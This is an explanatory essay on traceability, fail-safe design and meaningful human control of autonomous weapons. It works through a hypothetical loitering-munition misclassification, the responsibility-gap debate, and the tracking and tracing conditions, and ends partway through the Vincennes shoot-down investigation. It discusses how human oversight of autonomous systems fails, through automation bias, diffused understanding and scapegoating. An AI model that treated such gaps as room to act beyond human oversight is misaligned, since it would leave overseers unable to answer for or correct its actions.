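# Traceability and fail-safe design in autonomous weapons

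## What it means to trace a weapon's action to a human decision

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. States have not agreed on a definition, but this one is close to the working definition in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A remotely piloted drone does not meet this definition if its operator picks the target and fires. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews notes. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Two recurring concerns are traceability, the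 ability to follow a weapon's action back to its causes and the people behind it, and fail-safe design, which brings a system to a less dangerous state when a part, a link or an assumption fails.

### An imagined attack

Suppose a commander has a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. She sets the target type to self-propelled artillery, the area to a six-by-four-kilometre rectangle of farmland behind the enemy's front line, and the time limit to ninety minutes. Nobody will watch the flight, because the enemy is jamming radio links. Her operator launches the munition at 2:00 p.m. At 3:04 p.m., it dives on a combine harvester that has its unloading pipe swung out at the edge of a field, and kills the driver.

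The attack on the harvester would not have happened without decisions by many people, though none of them decided to attack it in the way a gunner decides to fire at a tank. Years earlier, engineers chose the sensors, collected the pictures used to train the software to recognize a self-propelled gun, and set the score above which a resemblance counts as a match. Their work produced a target profile, a stored description of a class of objects. Testers chose the conditions for trying it, which may or may not have included a harvest. Lawyers reviewed the weapon and officials bought it. The commander then picked a profile, an area and a time limit, relying on what her staff had told her about that farmland, and the operator launched the weapon.

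No human makes a decision during the next hour. The camera picks up a long vehicle with a tube on top (detection). The software compares the image with the profile and produces a score above the threshold (classification). The munition then dives, and people are not involved again until the inquiry.

An autonomous weapon differs from a rifle in the gap between the user's decision and the use of force. The weapon's surroundings at least partly trigger the strike, so the user has to decide earlier, based on assumptions about what conditions will be at that time. Bo and colleagues write that the people who configure and deploy the weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time. An operator with a working link may be able to supervise and override the weapon, but by default it needs no human input to strike.

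*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sorts the ways to narrow the gap into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment, and controls through human–machine interaction. The commander used the first kind when she set the target type, area and time. She could not control the environment, because the enemy held the land and she could not keep farmers off it, and she could not supervise the weapon while the links were jammed.

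The report also counts deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the parameters. The munition might disarm itself and come down in an empty field when the ninety minutes run out, or break off if it can no longer determine its position. Neither would have saved the driver. Every part worked, but the assumption that anything in the rectangle that looked like a gun was a gun proved false. A fail-safe needs a signal to trigger it, and a confident misclassification does not provide one.

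### Two senses of traceability

The inquiry into the harvester could be after two different things, and the word "traceability" covers both.

Technical traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system was built and what data, software and logic produced a given output. Traceability to a person is the ability to link the weapon's action to a human who understood the system and answers for its use. The same distinction appears in general computing standards. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering, cites an international standard for software life cycles that defines traceability as how well the parts of a project can be connected to each other, for instance a requirement to the test that checks it. That definition does not mention people, but the paper also quotes the American standards institute NIST's principle of tracing an action "to the entity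 on whose behalf the action is being taken".

Some writers define traceability broadly. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls for an account of how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns chatbots and similar systems rather than weapons, describes traceability as reconstructing the components, settings and decisions behind a system's behaviour, with links to the responsible parties. This is a sensible aim, but the broad definition makes it easy to miss that an army can have one kind of traceability and lack another.

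Take the harvester again, and suppose that the front line moves and the army recovers an intact memory chip from the wreck. Investigators now have the software version, the settings, the last images and the score. They load all of it into a laboratory copy and get the same result: harvester, gun, dive. The technical trace is excellent. Then they interview people. The engineers built what the contract asked for and tested it in a desert. The procurement office read a summary of the tests. The commander had heard that the munition "recognises self-propelled guns" and had no reason to think about farm machinery, and the operator followed an order. The investigators can explain every step, and they cannot find anyone who understood what the weapon would do in a field in August. (In the philosophical account of meaningful human control, the demand for at least one such person is the tracing condition;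 its partner, the tracking condition, concerns whether the system responds to the right reasons.)

In a different version of the case, the chip burned with the munition, but the commander had trained on the system and read the full test reports. She knew that it sometimes mistook farm machinery for guns, and she signed the order with that risk written down. The inquiry can establish within minutes who answers for the attack but not why the munition struck. The software may have scored the harvester as a gun, somebody may have loaded the wrong profile, or a component may have been faulty. The army may have two hundred more of these munitions in store, and it would not know whether to recall them.

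Even a surviving chip might leave that open. Bo and colleagues point out that users can see a machine-learning system's inputs and outputs but may not be able to see how it got from one to the other. They add that technical complexity makes it harder to tell a design defect from a user's malice or from negligence by the state.

The two kinds of traceability also differ in when an army can get them. It can get much of the technical kind through recorders, version control and better tests, although *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommendations for national security agencies, warns that the necessary infrastructure will raise costs and take significant work. Traceability to a person depends on what somebody understood before the launch. A log can preserve evidence of that understanding but can't supply it afterwards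 if it was missing.

Suppose the same software runs on a screen at headquarters, marks the harvester as a gun, and waits for an officer to press "approve". It is now a decision-support system, which proposes targets or actions for a human to approve or reject. By the definition above, it is not an autonomous weapon, and the log will record who approved the strike and when. But people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias), and an officer with twenty seconds and forty proposals may contribute no judgment of their own, even though their name is in the log. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) raised this problem using the example of a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons for friend or foe. He asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if the icon is wrong.

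### What the law of war asks for

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing another time. In the imagined attack, the harvester was a civilian object, so the munition struck something the law protects. Whether anyone broke the law is harder to determine, and depends largely on whether it was reasonable to send this weapon over farmland at harvest time, given the duty to take precautions.

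States also have a duty to investigate. They must search for people responsible for grave breaches, which are violations that amount to war crimes, and prosecute them or hand them over. They must also suppress other violations. According to Bo and colleagues, a state that fails to investigate serious allegations breaches its obligations. States mostly decide how to investigate, and there are no universal guidelines. Outside investigators depend on the state being willing to share its information, unless the UN Security Council has given them binding authority.

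A weapon whose actions nobody can trace to a human decision puts its owner in an awkward legal position. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) names three abilities needed to respect that law: to foresee the weapon's effects, to administer its operation within the rules, and to trace its operation and effects back to the relevant humans. The list is an interpretation and appears in no treaty. Governments have said similar things. Portugal wanted any use of force to be "retraceable to the human being operating the machine". The United Kingdom looked further back than the operator, and spoke of an auditable trail of the decision makers and of their assessments of whether the system suited a given theatre. There was also a dispute in Geneva over whether the word "traceability" belongs in an international text at all.

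### The responsibility gap

Tracing a weapon's action to a human decision assumes that some human is responsible for the action. Two philosophers have argued that there may be no such person.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. If the machine works as the manual specifies, the operator is responsible for the results; if it does not, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. These rules don't work for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of terrain with notes on how easy each stretch was to cross, and then drives into a hole because of what it has learned. The operator did not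 command this, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the data that led to the hole entered the machine on Mars. Nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and since Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give such machines up, society has to deal with this gap in responsibility.

Sparrow applied the argument to war. His example is an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. He considers three parties who might be blamed: the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and in any case a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk, like an artillery officer who knows that shells can land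 off target. But a shell does not select its target, and the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful way. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for each death, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Less of this applies to the harvester example than one might expect. The munition learned everything before it left the factory, so it lacks the most troubling feature of Matthias's rover, which is that it keeps changing in use. Matthias's point that a trained neural network can be tested but not inspected still applies. Sparrow grants that the autonomous weapons of his day are like other long-range weapons that may go awry, and on that view the commander answers for the harvester as she would for a stray shell. Sparrow's argument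 applies to machines that choose in some fuller sense.

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap even in those cases. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, holds that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check" and accept responsibility for whatever the machines do. With a blank check, someone is responsible, but that person might understand nothing about the machines, so it meets only half of what traceability to a person requires.

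In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks affirmed as a guiding principle that accountability cannot pass to machines, and existing law assigns responsibility in two ways. State responsibility covers any breach of IHL by people whose conduct counts as the state's, and it requires no personal fault unless the broken rule itself does. Individual criminal responsibility is much narrower. It covers war crimes and generally depends on what the accused intended or knew. The commander who had never heard of the harvester problem meant to hit a gun, so a prosecution would fail. The commander who had read the reports and launched anyway was arguably reckless, but Bo and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The engineers would be even harder to convict. To find them guilty of assisting a crime, a court would need proof that they knew of the conflict and knew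 that their work would help someone commit the crime, and the statute of the International Criminal Court also requires that they acted for that purpose.

So the reply to Matthias and Sparrow is strong for states but rather weak for individuals. It also depends on evidence, because a state can be held to account for a breach only if someone can show that the incident was a breach and not an accident. With an autonomous weapon, much of that evidence may be in a log that the state itself holds.

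### Four questions for real cases

Real attacks are more complicated than this one, and public information about them is uneven. Asking the same four questions about each makes them easier to compare.

1. What did a human decide? This means the particular decision, with its date and what the person knew at the time. "A human was in control" is not an answer.
2. What did the machine do? Some weapons only steer towards a target that a person has picked, while others detect, classify and attack. Manufacturers' descriptions often blur the difference.
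3. What record remained, and who could read it? A complete log in a ministry's safe is of little use to the driver's family or to a foreign court.
4. What could have stopped the attack? It might have been a person with a working link, a timer, a second program that checks the first, or a decision months earlier not to send the weapon there.

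## Guidance control: the tracking and tracing conditions

Saying that "a human was in control" of a weapon does not specify how much control the human had, or what kind. Since 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 has argued that the control must be "meaningful". Many governments adopted the word, partly because it was vague enough for states that disagree about autonomous weapons to share, but engineers cannot design a system to meet so vague a requirement. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define it precisely, starting from an older dispute about whether people control their own actions.

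### Control over one's own actions

Everything a person does has causes, in the brain, in upbringing and in circumstances. Compatibilists think that people can still be responsible for what they do, depending on the kind of process that led to the act. They disagree both with philosophers who conclude that nobody is responsible for anything and with those who conclude that humans must have a special power to escape these causes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a compatibilist theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), and called the control that responsibility requires "guidance control".

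Guidance control has two parts. The first concerns the mechanism that produces the act, which could be careful deliberation, a habit or a craving. It must be at least moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in many circumstances it would lead the person to recognize the relevant reasons, and in some of those circumstances to act on them. An agoraphobic who sees an injured stranger from her window may know that she ought to go out and help. But her phobia keeps her inside, and would do so almost however strong her reason to leave, so she is not to blame in the way that someone who stayed in to finish a film would be. The other circumstances used to judge a mechanism are hypothetical, and the person does not need the power to bring them about. They describe how the mechanism is disposed to work, as calling a glass fragile describes how easily it would break if dropped.

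The mechanism must also be the person's own. Someone who has been brainwashed may weigh reasons fluently, but in a way that somebody else implanted. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This involves believing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that way of deciding, so they cannot shift the blame for the result to the coin.

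### From a mind to a weapon

To apply this to weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first broaden what counts as the mechanism. Some philosophers of mind hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. If so, a commander, her staff, the targeting software and the munition can together form one mechanism that leads to an attack. Compatibilism suits this broader view because it does not tie responsibility to a power that only a human mind has, so handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically remove responsibility for it.

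The next step is to turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition. The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a viewer switches on the Wimbledon final and sees Federer win, unaware that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's match. Even if Federer goes on to win this year too, she does not know that he has won, because her belief does not track the fact. She would have believed he had won even if he had lost.

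The same test works for a weapon. Let P be "there are children at the target" and M the system's method of finding out. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were false, M would not report P;
- if P were true, M would report P.

Both concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record in past trials is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. The imagined munition in Section 1 has the same defect. In the desert trials, everything long with a tube on top was a gun, so the software could score well without tracking guns.

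The system must track the moral reasons of the relevant humans as well as the facts, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A probabilistic classifier can meet this condition if it is reliable enough for the purpose, though the two philosophers do not say how reliable it must be.

The last step turns ownership into the tracing condition. Moral philosophers already trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible for the crash because of the earlier choice to drink. With autonomous systems, responsibility can also be traced from one person to another. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that a pilot must check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow the pilot to do what duty requires in an emergency. The pilot relies on inspectors and engineers for much of that check, and if they did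 their part badly, responsibility can be traced to them. Designers must not make the check impossible or unreasonably hard.

Tracing therefore requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

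### Why pressing a button is not enough

In one example, an operator's only task is to press a button when a light comes on, and a bus full of children has driven into the target area. If the software controlling the light cannot recognize a bus, the light comes on and the operator presses the button, so the system fails to track the most important fact about the situation. The operator does not know what triggers the light and regards the attack as the machine's responsibility, so tracing also fails, at least for this operator. The system could still meet both conditions if the software reliably detected civilians and an engineer understood it thoroughly and accepted responsibility for what it does. In that case, the engineer's work would satisfy the conditions, and the operator would contribute to neither.

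Tracing can also fail when everyone involved is competent in their own job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited their machine is but leave responsibility for its use to the military. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine because they lack training. No single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap.

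By contrast, the legal scholar Roorda has argued that existing NATO targeting procedures are sufficient. Roorda reasons that commanders who follow them will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that if commanders ignore them, it is clear who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be meaningful at a distance and hours before the attack, but they doubt that requiring a real commander to make the necessary assessments means she can make them. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who listed what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon. These assessments include whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, how likely the enemy is to tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

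Satisfying both conditions does not guarantee good behaviour. On their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack can satisfy both, because the weapon does what she wants and she knows what it will do. She has committed a war crime and is clearly responsible for it. The commander in section 1 who had read the test reports satisfied tracing but not tracking, because she wanted to destroy guns and the munition could not tell them from harvesters.

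### Making the conditions usable

A designer who wants to satisfy the tracking condition has to know which reasons the system should respond to. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how close they are to the action, using automated cars as their example. A car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave it to get home early, so that she will be rested and do well at work. The reasons nearest to the action are "proximal", and tend to be simple and close to it in time. Those further back are "distal". *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) places a society's values and norms at the distal end and the driver's immediate control of the vehicle at the proximal end.

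The loitering munition's proximal reasons are its settings, namely the profile, the rectangle and the ninety minutes. The commander's plan to silence the enemy's artillery is a more distal reason, and her state's commitment to spare civilians is the most distal. The munition that killed the driver followed every setting, so it responded to the proximal reasons but not to the most distal one. The scale helps to find such a failure, but it doesn't rank reasons by importance, so an engineer still needs another basis for deciding which reason should take priority.

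*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the two conditions into four properties of a system, using automated cars and hiring software as cases. The first is a "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already define the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself, and the moral version also defines where it ought to. For the munition, it might exclude farmland at harvest time, even though the engine and camera work well there. The second property is that humans and machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. Here the commander thought the machine recognized guns, but it was detecting long objects with tubes.

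The third property orders three quantities. A person's ability to control the system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, information and time. If a car alerts its driver one second before a collision, the driver has full authority over the brakes but almost no ability to use them well. The fourth property is explicit links in both directions. People who make a morally significant decision should be aware at that moment of their responsibility for it (the forward link), and an investigator should be able to readily trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it (the backward link, which depends on logs).

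### Scoring the people behind the munition

Researchers on automated driving have also tried to measure tracing. In the method Calvert describes, the analyst first identifies the components of the driving system, including the human driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. The analyst then uses a "cascade" to assess how far each human involved can exert meaningful control and to produce a score.

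The table illustrates such a score with a simple version for the loitering munition. It rates three people from 0 to 5 on their control over the attack, their understanding of the system, and their awareness that they are responsible for it. The numbers are invented to match the version of the harvester case in which nobody had understood what the weapon would do in a field in August.

| | Control | Understanding | Awareness of responsibility | Lowest score |
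|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Operator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The programmer set the threshold for a match years ago and knows the software has trouble with long shapes. But he or she never saw it tested on farmland and assumes the army is responsible for its use. The commander, who chose the settings, fully accepts responsibility for the attack but knows only what one sentence in a briefing told her about the software. The operator could not influence the munition after launch.

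The commander's average is 3.3, which looks respectable. Averaging is the wrong method here, because a strong sense of responsibility does not make up for ignorance of what the weapon does. Tracing requires understanding and awareness in the same person, so each person's result is their lowest score. It also requires only one such person, so the result for the whole system is the highest of those lowest scores:

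T = max over people (min over criteria)

Here T is 1. Someone who assessed the team as a whole might take the best score in each column (4, 3 and 5) and report a lowest score of 3. The two results differ because the army had most of what it needed, but it was divided between the programmers and the commanders.

The score also helps in comparing remedies. Suppose the army gives the operator a jam-proof link and an abort button. The operator's control rises to 4, but understanding and awareness stay at 2, so T rises only to 2. If the army instead takes the commander through the test reports until her understanding reaches 4, T rises to 4 without any change to the weapon. She might still launch it over the farmland, but she would know enough not to.

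Such scores are easy to manipulate. An assessor who gives the commander 3 for understanding because she attended a course has tripled T, and in practice the assessor may well be the army itself. Specifying what she has to understand helps. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control over weapons into five facets. The first, awareness, covers both the weapon's functions and effects and the situation on the ground, such as what other objects are in the target area. The programmer knew something about the weapon and the commander knew something about the situation, but neither knew that the munition's weakness would matter on that particular farmland.

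Scores for individuals also leave out the institutions around them. Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio, drew up an oversight framework with three layers: the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that govern both. They divided each layer into the periods before, during and after the use of a weapon, and filled the resulting nine boxes with the controls that the Dutch armed forces already use. Controls before an operation include a mission mandate, rules of engagement and a setting for the weapon's permitted level of control. Afterwards, the military sends a report on each use of a weapon through the military police to the public prosecutor, and the government reports to parliament on the mission.

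The problem is in the middle column, which covers the time when the weapon is in use. Nobody then controls the particular steps an autonomous weapon takes towards its goal, and no independent institution monitors them, because targeting is an internal military process. In the harvester case, the middle column covers 2:00 to 3:04 p.m. The framework does not include a way to fill this column, but it shows that better paperwork before and after would not add control or oversight during that time.

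### Three roles for the human

A lawyer and a philosopher from Italy, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, start from the objections to autonomous weapons and ask what a human would have to do to answer each one. In the terms of their later work, the human has three roles:

- A *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunction or a misjudgment from becoming an unlawful attack. Systems based on machine learning can make bizarre errors that a person would notice at once.
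- An *accountability attractor* has enough control for a court to be able to convict them justly if the attack is a crime.
- A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent, and not an artefact, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The third role has the most far-reaching consequences. If the munition had found a real gun and killed its crew, there would have been no mistake for a fail-safe actor to prevent and no crime for a court to punish. It would still have killed several people without anyone deciding that these people should die. Better engineering could never remove this objection. The philosopher Susanne Burri rejects it, arguing that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. This reply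 may not persuade people who do not already share their view of human dignity, but the first two roles do not depend on it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe five levels of control. At the first, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks by itself while a human supervises and can stop it. At the fifth, it attacks without further human involvement. They want the first two levels to be the default, with exceptions only by international agreement. They think the fourth might be acceptable for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. They regard the fifth as incompatible with meaningful control, though their later work allows for cases where tight limits on space and time make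 each targeting decision reliably traceable to a human.

The loitering munition is at the fifth level, and twenty-four square kilometres for ninety minutes is not a tight limit. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also reject it as it stands, because it fails the tracking condition. But they leave open that a future weapon with just as much autonomy could pass, given better technology and training and the right kind of operation. So the two accounts agree about most existing weapons but disagree about what research could achieve.

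### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that choosing the relevant people and reasons is a moral decision, on which people who accept the account can still disagree.

Herman Veluwenkamp, another philosopher at Delft, found that the word "reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is a state of mind that leads someone to act, such as a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. The commander mistakenly believed that anything in the rectangle that looked like a gun would be a gun, so a munition that perfectly tracked her motivating reasons would have acted on that mistake.

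Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Addicts act on their motivating reasons, but they cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. This seems right, but it complicates the case of the commander who plans an unlawful attack. Her weapon responds to what she wants, but not to the facts that count against the attack. If only normative reasons matter, the weapon does not satisfy the tracking condition, and the claim that her crime was under meaningful human control needs another defence.

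He also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that moral reasons are the same for everybody, as many consequentialists do. On that view, the fact that a farmer would die is equally a reason for the programmer, the commander and a stranger. A munition that responds to that fact responds to everyone's reasons equally, so tracking cannot help to show who is responsible. One could reply that tracing identifies the responsible person and tracking only establishes that the system behaves acceptably. This reply saves the account but gives tracking a smaller role than its defenders hoped.

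### Can a munition respond to proportionality?

Judging proportionality requires knowing the military advantage of an attack, and the advantage of destroying one gun depends on the wider plan. A gun that covers tomorrow's river crossing is worth far more than the same gun without ammunition, but the two look the same in a camera image. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics of autonomous weapons that the robots of their day could not track such reasoning.

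Their partial answer is that the condition applies to the whole system, not only to the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane. Similarly, a commander can judge proportionality before launch and then confine the weapon to a place and time in which her judgment will remain valid. The munition then only has to stay within those limits. This may work well on the open sea.

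It works less well over farmland. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich holds that a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without the order. To know that she has such control, she must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. Her confidence should fall as the area becomes more crowded and as time passes. By 3:04 p.m. the munition was operating on a judgment more than an hour old, and it could not detect that a harvester had arrived.

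### When the named person is a scapegoat

If the rules require a responsible human, an army may do no more than name one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position this person can end up in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organization behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. The operator in the harvester case, who scored 1 for control and whose name is on the launch order, would be vulnerable to this kind of blame.

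Defenders of the account can reply that such a person does not satisfy the tracing condition. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing should ensure that somebody in the chain is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just identify someone to blame afterwards. They warn that blame without real control is unfair and hard to enforce in court. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly reject scapegoats. Under their inequality, people with almost no ability to influence the attack can carry almost no responsibility for it, even if they are responsible on paper.

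This is a good reply to Elish's worry in principle, but the definition of tracing has a loophole because it only requires the person to be "in the position to understand" the system. An army could give the operator a 300-page manual, collect a signature, and claim that the operator had been in that position. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set a stricter standard by saying that people who make morally significant decisions should demonstrate their understanding of the system's effects. An inquiry would then need better evidence than a signature to establish what the operator and the commander actually understood at 2:00 p.m.

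## Two investigated shoot-downs: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are ground units armed with guided missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These weapons were not fully autonomous, since the captain of the Vincennes turned a key to fire and the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide. But both crews knew their target only as a symbol and some numbers on a screen.

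### Seven minutes in the Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so people had to judge it. The main source on the shoot-down is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which reports on an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and includes comments by the senior officers who reviewed it.

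When the airliner took off, the ship had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. Captain Will Rogers also had reasons to fear an air attack. Iraq had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to the joint civil and military airport at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Crews had standing instructions to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy".

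The table compares the data Aegis recorded with what the crew did, reported or later remembered. Times are UTC and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Aegis data on the airliner | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator sees a transponder code that Iranian F-14s use, and reports a possible F-14 |
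| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 to headquarters. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises his hand in acknowledgement |
| 0652 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers has permission to fire but waits |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 0654 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The ship fires. Two operators later remember an altitude of 7,800 feet |

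Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05. The first missile hit 38 seconds later at 13,500 feet, while the airliner was still inside its assigned corridor. The ship had radioed warnings on a military and a civil distress frequency and received no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civil frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

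### What the tapes contradicted

The ship's computers recorded the radar track, the transponder replies, which aircraft operators selected at their consoles and which buttons they pressed. The tapes are detailed enough to show that one operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times without success because a colleague who had to authorize it kept pressing the wrong buttons.

The tapes also show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit, and that its transponder sent only one code, 6760 on Mode III, a channel that any aircraft can use. Sailors on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also testified that the airliner was climbing. But on the day of the attack, the Vincennes crew reported a target descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and sending an F-14's code. The Pentagon's early statements were wrong too. As the tapes reached a naval laboratory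 for analysis, a spokesman backed away from the claim that the airliner had been up to five miles outside its corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*.

Fogarty found a probable explanation for the F-14 code. The operator who saw it was querying transponders with a separate device, which picked up replies only from a range that he had to set by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the device stayed set to the range of Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there to the ship. He probably read such an aircraft's code and mistook it for the airliner's. A colleague, the tactical information coordinator, then queried the airliner again and received only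 a Mode III reply, but he kept calling it an F-14.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The coordinator repeated them whenever there was a gap on the ship's command circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have distorted whatever did not fit. Fogarty also offered the simpler explanation that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or read out ranges that other people took for altitudes.

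Some of the crew may have been recalling altitudes from after the attack. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, and the tapes show it passing through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the altitude mistake by far the most puzzling and acknowledged that the inquiry had not reconciled the crew's belief with the data.

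The ship's radio warnings make the report of a dive even more puzzling. They gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 0649, 7,000 feet at 0651 and 10,000 feet at 0652. Crew members were radioing these rising figures to the aircraft about a minute before Rogers heard that it was diving.

### Did a reused track number mislead the crew?

Some accounts attribute the error on the Vincennes to a mix-up over track numbers, which Aegis assigns to each aircraft and ships exchange over a data link. The theory is that someone on board looked up the airliner under an old number and got the altitude of a different aircraft, which was descending.

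Much of this did happen, according to the timeline in the US Department of Defense report. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474. A minute later the Sides reported it as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 0651 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away. At 0652 an operator on the Vincennes selected the new 4474, which was flying at 448 knots, for five seconds.

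Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. This doesn't quite rule out the theory that someone used the old number, 4474. The five-second look could explain why some of the crew remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, although its recorded speed just before the launch was 385 knots.

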